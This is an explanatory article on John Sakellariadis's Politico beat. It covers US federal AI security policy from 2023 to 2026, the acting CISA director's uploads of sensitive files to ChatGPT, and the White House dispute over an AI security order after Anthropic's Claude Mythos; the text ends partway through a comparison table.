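# John Sakellariadis's Politico reporting on federal AI security policy

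## The reporter, the agencies and federal AI security policy from 2023 to 2025

John Sakellariadis has covered cybersecurity for Politico since August 2022. Roush (2022), in *Politico hires Sakellariadis to cover cybersecurity*, reported that Sakellariadis had just finished a year in Athens on a Fulbright grant. His research there dealt with ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Before the grant he worked as a reporter and research analyst. ELIAMEP's *John Sakellariadis*, a profile from the Greek think tank where he was a junior research fellow, lists Slate, The Record, National Review, SupChina and Global Americans among the outlets he wrote for. In early August 2022 the Atlantic Council published his *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022), a policy paper on why these attacks surged against the United States in the summer of 2021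 and why they remained a threat. The Atlantic Council's summary dates the main change to 2016 to 2019, when criminals moved from automated campaigns to extorting chosen targets.

The information here about Sakellariadis's Politico articles is second-hand, from official documents and independent accounts. The policies of 2023 to 2025 are background to his beat, and this section does not attribute any particular story about them to him. They are also background to two cases that became public in 2026: the acting CISA director's uploads to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, which Politico reported in January 2026, and a White House dispute over a security order after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model.

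### AI security and the agencies responsible for it

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from attack, theft and leaks. An attacker might add false examples to a model's training data, steal the finished model, or extract private information from it. Defending against attacks that use AI is a different task. A criminal who uses a chatbot to find a flaw in a water company's software is attacking an ordinary computer system, and the company may own no AI. The company still has to find and fix the flaw before the attacker finds it, but it has less time to do so.

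Federal documents do not always distinguish between these two jobs. CISA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used "AI security" for both, and also for defenders' use of AI tools. The NSA's usage is narrower. The web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, founded as the AI Security Center, defines the field as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's current term for AI.) The NSA treats this as an extension of ordinary secure software development, in which the training data, the training tools, the model itself and its capabilities need protection as well as the code.

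The narrower meaning is more useful for understanding the policies of these years. A single executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, often contains clauses of both kinds, and a later president can delete one kind and keep the other.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the three bodies that matter most here, is the civilian cyber defence agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It helps civilian federal agencies protect their networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and water, much of which private companies run. In AI policy it has worked mainly through guidance, exercises and information sharing.

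The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals. It also has a cybersecurity branch, which it says protects national security systems, with a focus on weapons and military suppliers. The same flaw in an AI product could therefore concern CISA when a civilian department runs the product and the NSA when a weapons maker does.

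The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Its role in AI security grew slowly. Neither the main security sections of President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order nor the AI section of his January 2025 cybersecurity order assigned the office a task by name. President Donald Trump's June 2025 rewrite of the cybersecurity order's AI section named it as one of several White House offices with which departments had to coordinate.

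### The policies of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest security provision used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make the companies that build the largest models report to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who held the model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and what physical and digital measures protected them. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. The companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to look for flaws.

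This requirement obliged companies to report on their security, but not to protect their weights in any particular way. A developer with poor security would have complied by describing it accurately. The government would then have known about the problem, which voluntary arrangements could not guarantee.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. It would take longer in practice because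 real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

Other clauses dealt with attacks that use AI. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The rules would also make foreign resellers of American cloud services check their customers' identities.

The order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess, within 90 days and every year after that, how the use of AI might expose each sector to failures, physical attacks or cyberattacks, in coordination with CISA's director. DHS had 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials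 had to coordinate steps towards making suitable parts of them compulsory. This last step mattered most to industry because it would have turned advice into regulation.

The order also gave the Defense Department and DHS 180 days each to complete a pilot project that used AI, including large language models, to find and fix flaws in important government software. Defense was responsible for national security systems and DHS for the rest. CISA carried out the DHS pilot, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page.

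CISA published its roadmap two weeks or so after the order, in November 2023. The agency organised its work into five "lines of effort", each with a list of tasks. One task from each gives an idea of the whole:

1. *Using AI responsibly within CISA.* The agency undertook to write workplace guidance for generative AI, the category to which ChatGPT belongs.
2. *Assuring AI systems.* CISA planned to take a flaw in an AI system through its coordinated disclosure process, in which the finder and the maker of a product agree on how to fix and announce a flaw, to see whether the process worked for AI.
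3. *Protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI.* CISA would set up JCDC.AI, a group within its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where the agency and private companies plan and share information.
4. *Working with other agencies, foreign partners and the public.* CISA would write AI security guidance jointly with foreign governments and publish it under their shared names.
5. *Building expertise.* The agency would recruit interns, fellows and staff with AI skills, partly through a special DHS hiring system for cyber workers.

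The third line shows how easy it is to mix up the two jobs. Its title is about attackers who use AI, but CISA gave JCDC.AI the task of handling threats to AI systems, and the first result CISA hoped for was AI systems that were safe from manipulation. An infrastructure operator reading the document might reasonably have wondered which problem the group was meant to address.

A larger weakness was how CISA planned to judge its progress. It proposed to count publications and meetings for the third line of effort, and to measure the share of its AI guidance written with partners for the fourth. Both measures track activity, so an agency could do well on them while the systems it advised on stayed as easy to break into as before. CISA acknowledged that good measures were hard to find and promised more specific ones in its yearly operating plans.

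The NSA's AI Security Center, which also dates from 2023, is meant to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Its three jobs are to detect and counter flaws in AI systems, build partnerships with industry and outside experts, and develop and promote good security practice. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The NSA can contribute intelligence that CISA mostly cannot. Analysts who watch foreign hackers may learn which AI systems those hackers are studying, and can warn the makers before an attack. The agency does not publish on the center's page how often this has happened.

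### What changed in 2025

Biden's administration was still adding to this structure in its last week. On 14 January 2025 CISA (2025) released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a product of the partnership that the roadmap had promised to bring into AI. The playbook sets out how a company can report an incident or a flaw in an AI system, what legal protections cover the information, and what CISA will do once it has the report. CISA had rehearsed this sort of cooperation on 13 June 2024, in what its CISA page describes as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. (In a tabletop exercise the participants talk through an imagined emergency.)

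Everything in the playbook is voluntary. A company that finds an intruder in its training systems may well prefer to stay silent for fear of how customers, competitors and lawyers would react, and the playbook can only make it easier to report the intrusion. Unlike much of the 2023 material, though, the playbook is clearly about AI security in the narrow sense.

Two days later, on 16 January, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, a broad cybersecurity order with a section on AI. Trump took office on 20 January and revoked the 2023 AI order the same day, as a presidential letter to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The revocation removed the legal instruction behind the reporting of model weights and the planned move towards compulsory infrastructure guidelines. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership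 in AI. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the administration's early actions as mostly an effort to reduce regulation.

On 6 June 2025, Trump amended the January cybersecurity order through Executive Order 14306 rather than revoking it. Readers can compare the two texts clause by clause to see which parts of Biden's AI security policy he kept. The January wording is in the Federal Register (2025), and the replacement is in the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

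| Subject | Biden's text, January 2025 | Trump's text, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI to defend the energy sector | A pilot programme, with private companies where appropriate, followed by an assessment | Deleted |
| AI for military cyber defence | A Defense Department programme using advanced models, within 270 days | Deleted |
| Data for cyber defence research | Prioritise funding for large labelled datasets, and open existing datasets to academics | Open existing datasets to academics by 1 November 2025 |
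| Research priorities | Four topics: how people and AI work together in defence, the security of AI coding tools, secure design of AI systems, and recovery from incidents involving AI | Deleted |
| Flaws and break-ins in AI systems | Bring them into existing vulnerability management within 150 days, coordinating with the White House budget office | Same duty, by 1 November 2025, with ONCD and the White House science office added to the coordination |

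The provision in the last row is the most important for AI security. The Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence must use their existing procedures for software flaws to record, respond to and report flaws in AI systems, and to share "indicators of compromise", the traces an intruder leaves. CISA had a similar aim in its 2023 roadmap, where it promised to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities. Trump therefore kept an idea already in federal policy and involved more White House offices.

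He also gave the departments about four and a half more months. Biden's 150-day deadline would have fallen on 15 June, nine days after the new order. It is not clear from either text whether the departments needed the extension.

The deletions affected both the use of AI to defend other systems and the security of AI itself. The energy pilot and the military programme were of the first kind, while three of the four research topics were about making AI systems safer or recovering when something went wrong with them. The June order is therefore better described as keeping the duties that agencies could carry out within their existing routines and dropping those that called for new programmes or directed research money. In keeping with this, Trump also removed a sentence from the section's opening in which Biden, after remarking on AI's promise for cyber defence, said that the government must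 speed up its development and use of AI.

After the deletion from the executive order, the Defense Department could still use advanced models in cyber defence, and research agencies could still fund work on secure AI design. But they no longer had a presidential deadline for showing results.

Biden had also wanted NIST to identify minimum cybersecurity practices, and federal purchasing rules to require them of contractors who supply information technology to the government. Although this requirement sat outside the AI section, on its face it would have covered companies selling AI products. Trump's new version of the section on agency practice omits the requirement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the June order as correcting "problematic elements" in earlier orders and turning towards protection against foreign threats and secure technology practices.

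Both versions of the order exempt national security systems from most provisions, including the AI section. The civilian systems that CISA helps protect and the national security systems that the NSA helps protect therefore remained under different rules.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. McDermott summarises its three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under DHS, where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about threats to AI. It also calls for updating CISA's incident response playbooks to cover AI systems. Both proposals resemble work CISA was already doing through JCDC.AI. The plan states what the administration wants but has less force than an order, and agencies still have to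 find the staff and money to carry it out.

Staffing was the difficulty at CISA, which lost roughly a third of its workforce during 2025. A published guide remains useful after its writers have left, but other parts of the agency's AI work need staff. When a company follows the playbook and reports a break-in, an analyst has to receive the report, compare it with others and warn those at risk. The roadmap's fifth line of effort, hiring and keeping AI specialists, was the most exposed to the cuts. The cuts probably limited CISA's role in AI security more than any clause that Trump struck from the January order, although the effect can't be measured from the official texts.

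### What continued

Under Trump, CISA continued to publish the kind of joint guidance it had promised in the fourth line of its roadmap. In May 2025 CISA, the NSA and the FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published advice on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. It covers data from outside suppliers, data that an attacker has deliberately corrupted, and data that gradually diverges from what the model was trained on. In December 2025 CISA and its Australian counterpart led the publication of a second document, on safely adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The NSA was among the partners.

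Neither document is binding. They are useful because they give an engineer at a power company one set of agreed recommendations instead of several that conflict. The subject of the December guidance also follows from the 2023 risk assessments, in which Biden had asked agencies to consider how AI might make infrastructure easier to break. His order was no longer in force by December, but the question still had practical importance for anyone running a power plant.

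CISA's AI page still presented the roadmap's five lines of effort as the agency's plan in September 2025, about eight months after Trump revoked the order on which the roadmap was partly based. CISA has since marked the document "archive". In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places in the same series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

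The NSA's center also survived the change of president, and is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA does not explain the new name on the center's page, but the likely reason is an order that Trump signed in September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that under the order every executive agency had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its public communications and other documents, except those that rest on statute. Outside government, the phrase usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In the order it has the ordinary legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the center's new name does not limit its work to the most powerful models.

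## The acting CISA director's use of ChatGPT

On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded sensitive contracting files to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, credits the story to Sakellariadis in a letter sent to Gottumukkala nine days later. The story concerns AI security in a narrow sense, because the risk was that a user's data would leak through an AI product, and nobody attacked ChatGPT or used it to attack anything else.

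Gottumukkala joined CISA as deputy director in May 2025 and served as acting director because the Senate had not confirmed a director. He had been South Dakota's chief information officer while Kristi Noem was governor, and Noem appointed him to CISA after she became Secretary of Homeland Security. He had no cybersecurity leadership experience before he took charge of the agency, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

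### The exception, the uploads and the review

DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees at the time. The department worried that systems outside the government would keep or reuse sensitive information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). Gottumukkala asked for an exception soon after he arrived. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that his request went to CISA's own Office of the Chief Information Officer, so the people who handled it worked for the agency he was running.

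After receiving the exception, he uploaded contracting documents. None was classified, but at least some were marked "for official use only", a label agencies put on unclassified material they do not mean to release to the public. A contracting file with this marking might contain a supplier's prices or a technical description of a system the agency is buying, or it might contain little that an outsider could use. The press accounts do not describe the contents of these files.

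The number of files is also unknown. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, says there were at least four and links to Grassley's letter, but Grassley gives no number in it and asks CISA for a list.

The officials said DHS's security software flagged the uploads in August 2025 and issued several automated warnings. Senior DHS officials then began an internal review of whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala went over what he had uploaded with senior DHS officials. He also met with CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss the incident and how to properly handle material marked "for official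 use only."

Department policy requires an investigation when someone exposes sensitive but unclassified information. Investigators are supposed to establish the exposure's cause and effect, then decide whether to discipline anyone. According to TechRepublic, penalties can range from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance. The review therefore suggests that DHS took the warnings seriously enough to follow its procedure, but doesn't mean that it found a violation.

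All of this comes from four DHS officials whom Politico did not name, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Three said that Gottumukkala had personally requested the exception. Two described his meeting with senior officials, and two said that the review reached department level. Only one said that several warnings came in the first week of August. One also gave the story's harshest judgement, which TechRepublic quotes: Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get access to ChatGPT, "and then he abused it".

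Most later press accounts repeat Politico's interviews, so they add little evidence. CISA's response was most of what other outlets obtained themselves. OpenAI was the obvious party to ask about what reached its servers, but neither it nor CISA had replied to The Independent when it published *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*.

### What happens to an uploaded file

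When an official uploads a government document to a public chatbot, a copy goes to the company's computers, outside the government's control. The service extracts the text and gives it to the model with the user's question so that the model can summarise or rewrite the document. The company usually keeps the file with the conversation for some time. Whether anyone sees that copy depends on the company's staff, security and deletion rules.

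The company may also use the text to train later models. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* identifies this as the main danger, since a model trained on a file might disclose parts of it to other users. Language models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but this is more likely with text that appears many times than with a contracting file that appears once. The risk also depends on whether the company trains on that user's conversations, and nobody has reported how Gottumukkala's account was set up.

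Several news reports overstated this risk. Mediaite, for example, wrote that everything uploaded to the public version could appear in answers to the app's 700 million users. Those users cannot open one another's files, and the number of users is a poor measure of how likely a leak is. The more certain problem was that a private company held documents the government had marked as unsuitable for release.

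DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, for this kind of work. The department configured it so that what employees type or upload stays inside federal networks. The department decides where copies are kept and for how long, and it can investigate a mistake without a company's help. An internal tool can still give a wrong answer or expose a document to a colleague who shouldn't see it. Gottumukkala's reason for wanting ChatGPT when DHSChat existed is not public.

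The automated warnings support the claim that sensitive material left the network, as does the officials' account of Gottumukkala's meetings, but the warnings are limited evidence. Software that guards against data loss typically checks what leaves a network for signs of trouble, such as a restricted marking in a document or a website on a blocked list. A warning shows only that something matched one of the software's rules. It doesn't show why the employee sent the file, whether anyone outside read it, or whether the disclosure did any damage, which was a question for the review. The number of warnings also doesn't reveal the number of documents, since a single file may set off several warnings and a batch of files may set off only one.

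### CISA's reply

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, responded for the agency by email. She said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She told Politico that he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. CISA continued to block ChatGPT by default. Hansen, a reporter for the government technology outlet MeriTalk, also received a statement directly from McCarthy, so Politico is not the only source for the agency's response.

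| Point | The unnamed officials | CISA's published comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Gottumukkala had an exception to the block | Agrees |
| How he got it | He asked for it himself and, in one official's view, forced the agency to agree | An authorised, temporary exception of a kind that some employees received |
| Documents | He uploaded contracting files marked "for official use only" | No direct answer |
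| Dates | The software issued warnings in August, several of them in the first week | He last used ChatGPT in mid-July |
| Review | DHS assessed the possible harm | No direct answer |

The two sides therefore agree that the head of the agency used ChatGPT for work while most of the department could not. CISA repeated this in a statement on 28 January, which Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reported the next day. "Shadow AI" normally means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. The term fits this case badly, because Gottumukkala had approval and the department's software was monitoring his use.

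The uploads probably took place, though the public evidence for them still comes from the officials. McCarthy did not deny them in the comments that news outlets quoted. That is weaker than an admission, since a press office may decline to discuss an internal review for many reasons. But CISA could easily have denied a false report that the director had uploaded restricted files, and it disputed the date instead.

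The dates are harder to reconcile. The statement from CISA, which Gottumukkala led, contradicts the officials' timeline but doesn't disprove it, so IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* goes too far in treating it as disproof. Both sides could be right if the software, or the staff who check its results, flagged July uploads some weeks later. Or one side may be mistaken. Access logs would settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

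The difference of a few weeks matters because the exception was temporary. If the exception ended in July, any use in August would have been unauthorised. If it was still in force in August, the later date would hardly affect whether the use was permitted, but it would mean CISA gave the press a wrong date.

Permission to use ChatGPT also does not settle whether Gottumukkala was allowed to put restricted documents into it. *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, conflates the two when it describes him as authorised to upload the contracting materials. CISA claimed only that he had permission to use the tool. Freestone makes the distinction well, noting that an organisation can approve a tool without governing everything its staff do with it. An exception might allow an official to draft a speech with ChatGPT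 but not to upload a contract.

The phrase "DHS controls in place" does not resolve this either, because CISA did not say what the controls were. They may have included the monitoring software that produced the warnings. If so, they alerted the department but, according to the officials, did not stop the files from leaving.

CISA has also questioned the motives of people who talk to reporters about Gottumukkala. When Politico reported that he had tried to remove Costello in January 2026, McCarthy blamed "disgruntled individuals at CISA" for inaccurate or incomplete information. The same suspicion could apply to the ChatGPT story, since some officials plainly disliked their director. But CISA itself confirmed the exception, one of the facts they supplied.

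### Grassley's letter

Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 and asked for answers by 19 February. His letter cites only Sakellariadis's article for its account of the incident, including CISA's side. It is therefore good evidence that Sakellariadis wrote the story and that a senior senator took an interest in it, but it does not independently confirm the uploads.

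He asked eight questions, beginning with whether the allegations were accurate. He asked why Gottumukkala had sought permission to use the public version of ChatGPT and requested the records related to the approval. He also asked what "short-term and limited" had meant on paper and in practice, and whether anyone had given Gottumukkala guidance on it. Some form of guidance should have existed, since CISA had promised in its 2023 roadmap to write workplace rules for generative AI.

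Grassley's most useful requests were for a list and copies of all the uploaded documents and for an unredacted copy of the review. These would show how sensitive the material was and what DHS concluded about it. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, which the press accounts had not covered. Deletion would have reduced the number of people who could later obtain the files, though it could not undo any training that had already taken place. Finally, he asked whether Gottumukkala still used the public version of ChatGPT for official business or planned to.

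Public Citizen wanted the Senate to go further and hold a public hearing. J.B. Branch, the group's advocate on large technology companies, called the uploads "a fireable offense" for a CISA director and also blamed failures of procurement and governance. The public evidence better supports his criticism of procurement and governance, because someone at CISA approved the exception and the agency has not explained what conditions, if any, came with it.

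No reply to Grassley appears to be public. The department's funding ran out before his deadline. In *Status of Department of Homeland Security Operations*, Vought (2026) told DHS on 13 February to carry out its plans for an orderly shutdown that night. The shutdown could have delayed a reply, but neither CISA nor Grassley has given it as a reason.

Grassley raised the subject again on 11 June, in a letter to Gottumukkala's successor about a different leak. A contractor's employee had reportedly left passwords and cloud access keys for CISA's systems in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the letter, Grassley mentions his February inquiry but no answer to it. He still refers to "allegations" and writes that the former acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information. This wording suggests that he had not received a reply that settled the matter,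 although CISA could have answered him privately.

The review's conclusions are also not public, so it is not known whether DHS found any harm, decided that Gottumukkala had broken policy, or disciplined him. TechRepublic reported in January that it was unclear what the reviewers had concluded, if anything. Freestone, writing in September, mentions the review but gives no result.

### The change of acting director

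Gottumukkala was still acting director on 11 February, when he submitted his *Oversight Hearing* testimony (2026) to a House subcommittee on the likely effects of a shutdown. DHS removed him from the post on 26 February, a month after the ChatGPT story, and he became director of strategic implementation at the department's headquarters. A DHS official confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, replaced him as acting director (*CISA acting director moved to new DHS role*, 2026).

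The department did not connect the move with ChatGPT. A senior official praised Gottumukkala for "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and for saving money on contracts. In Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), the official described the new role as part of Noem's efforts against "waste, fraud and abuse". That explains what DHS wanted him to do next better than it explains why he had to leave CISA to do it. Anonymous praise at the time of a reassignment is also weak evidence of the reason for it.

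Gottumukkala had other troubles that could explain the move at least as well. Politico reported that he had failed a polygraph he needed to pass for access to sensitive intelligence. At least six career employees went on leave after the test, which DHS called "unsanctioned". Gottumukkala told Congress in January that he did not "accept the premise" that he had failed. He had also clashed with Costello, and other political appointees blocked his first attempt to remove Costello. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he succeeded on 26 February, hours before his own removal.

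There is no public evidence that the uploads led to the dispute between the two men, although Costello had taken part in the August discussions about ChatGPT.

Raw Story's *Noem refused to fire 'asleep at the wheel' ally* summarizes a later Politico report based on unnamed insiders. It points to complaints about Gottumukkala's competence and his cuts to important contracts, and says Noem delayed removing him because she feared how it would reflect on her. By this second-hand account, the discontent began within weeks of his arrival, well before the ChatGPT story. That story may have added to the pressure on him, but nothing public shows that it caused his removal.

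Andersen had much more experience in the field, including senior technology posts at the Coast Guard and the Navy. CISA employees who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive welcomed the change, though one person familiar with the agency expected little stability until the Senate confirmed a director. By then, Trump had renominated Sean Plankey, whose first nomination lapsed at the end of 2025 after senators from both parties placed holds on it. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Trump chose an executive from the data analysis company Palantir for the post. CISA had been without a permanent director for nearly 22 months at that point.

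## The 2026 dispute over a White House AI security order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, a few weeks after Nick Andersen became acting director of CISA. The company said that, if a user told it to, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the administration's later order on AI and cybersecurity to this model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then-Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with leading bankers to discuss what such a tool could do to the financial system.

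Their main worry was that criminals or foreign states would attack with similar tools, which is not AI security in the narrow sense. But the two problems were connected, because anyone who stole Mythos would gain its hacking ability without Anthropic's limits on who could use it.

### Which agencies had Mythos

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public but gave access to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. The NSA was one of the others, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Axios had two unnamed sources for the NSA's use of the model but could not establish what the agency did with it. Most other users were looking for flaws in their own systems. The NSA's parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous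 weapons.

Axios' *CISA lacks Anthropic's Mythos* reported, also from two unnamed sources, that CISA had no access to Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for security risks, was reportedly trying it out. CISA therefore had to advise banks and power companies about a tool it could not examine, while some financial institutions could use it. Axios could not say whether the upheaval at CISA had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model. The Treasury and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, were both negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

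The White House was also considering how to handle future models. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a possible executive order giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, and an ONCD framework under which the Pentagon would safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

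### Bessent and Cairncross

Politico reported that Bessent pushed for an order partly because he thought Cairncross was "not moving swiftly enough" on the risks to critical infrastructure and finance. It also reported that several officials and people in industry doubted Cairncross had the expertise to lead on such a technical subject. Frazier (2026) cites both reports in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, an article for the national security law publication Lawfare. Frazier credits Politico but does not name its reporters, so it is unclear from the article whether Sakellariadis wrote either story. The doubts about Cairncross's expertise were public by 20 May, when The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) mentioned them.

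Cairncross had spent his career in political and private leadership posts and had never worked in cybersecurity or studied it. He told a senator at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a "technical background in cyber", but said he had worked in organisations that hackers had targeted. Chris Inglis, who had previously held the post, and other cybersecurity professionals endorsed him anyway, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. Their support was reasonable because the job consists largely of getting agencies with their own engineers to work together, though technical knowledge matters more when those agencies disagree about how dangerous a new model is.

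The complaint about speed is harder to judge, because neither Frazier nor Axios identifies a decision that Cairncross delayed. Frazier treats the reported slowness as opposition to stronger action and says this conflicts with Cairncross's promise, in written answers to the Senate, to improve information sharing between government and industry. But slowness alone doesn't show that Cairncross was opposed. A White House official told TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, that he was "stuck in the middle" between advisers who wanted a hands-off policy and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted a tougher one. On this account, Cairncross was looking for terms that industry would accept and that would still protect the government. Treasury could have seen the same negotiations as delay.

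By mid-June the clash had deepened, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Axios relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may also have spoken to Politico. ONCD did not respond to Axios' questions. In the statement Axios published, White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president's team, including both men, was "working closely together" on cyber and national security, but she did not address either man's complaint.

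Cairncross explained the policy at the Black Hat security conference in August. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reported that he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" through which companies and the government could share information and respond to a breach. He said formal regulation would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. On 1 October he added that once the government becomes directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse. He also described pilot projects with rural hospitals and on defence infrastructure, according to Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*.

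Bessent also defended a voluntary policy, so the known disagreement between the two men is about urgency and who should lead. There is little public evidence that they disagreed about compulsory rules.

### David Sacks and the cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance.

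David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, had spoken to Trump shortly before. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn, drawing on press accounts, says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI models, also called the president. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Politico also reported a more mundane explanation, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

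Sacks argued that the leading companies already let the government test their models, so the order would add delay for little gain. He feared that a voluntary review would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. He thought the delay mattered because of competition with China. "We're only six to nine months ahead," he said in a television interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In the same interview he conceded that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon".

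The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. By Sacks's own figures, the full 90 days would equal between a third and a half of the American lead. But the wait could be shorter, and a company could use the time to run its own tests or train its next model. A later release would delay sales and customers' use of the model but would not set back the company's research. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the delay would be a real drawback, and they question whether CAISI could keep up, since companies had recently released six models within three months. They still think the security benefit justifies the delay.

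His fear of compulsory licensing has some basis. The drafters had written that nothing in the review section authorised licensing, but a later president could replace the order. Trump's administration, however, did not need a licensing scheme to restrict a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that this happened before the agencies could have set up the order's testing process. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without settled rules the government would deal with companies case by case.

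Trump also faced pressure for stricter rules. Days before the cancelled signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to require tests of powerful models before release.

### The May draft and the June order

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without the planned ceremony. The table compares the draft that Gizmodo published with the signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register.

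| Subject | Draft withdrawn in May | Order signed on 2 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides which models qualify for review | The NSA's director, after consulting Cairncross, CISA's director and others | Same |
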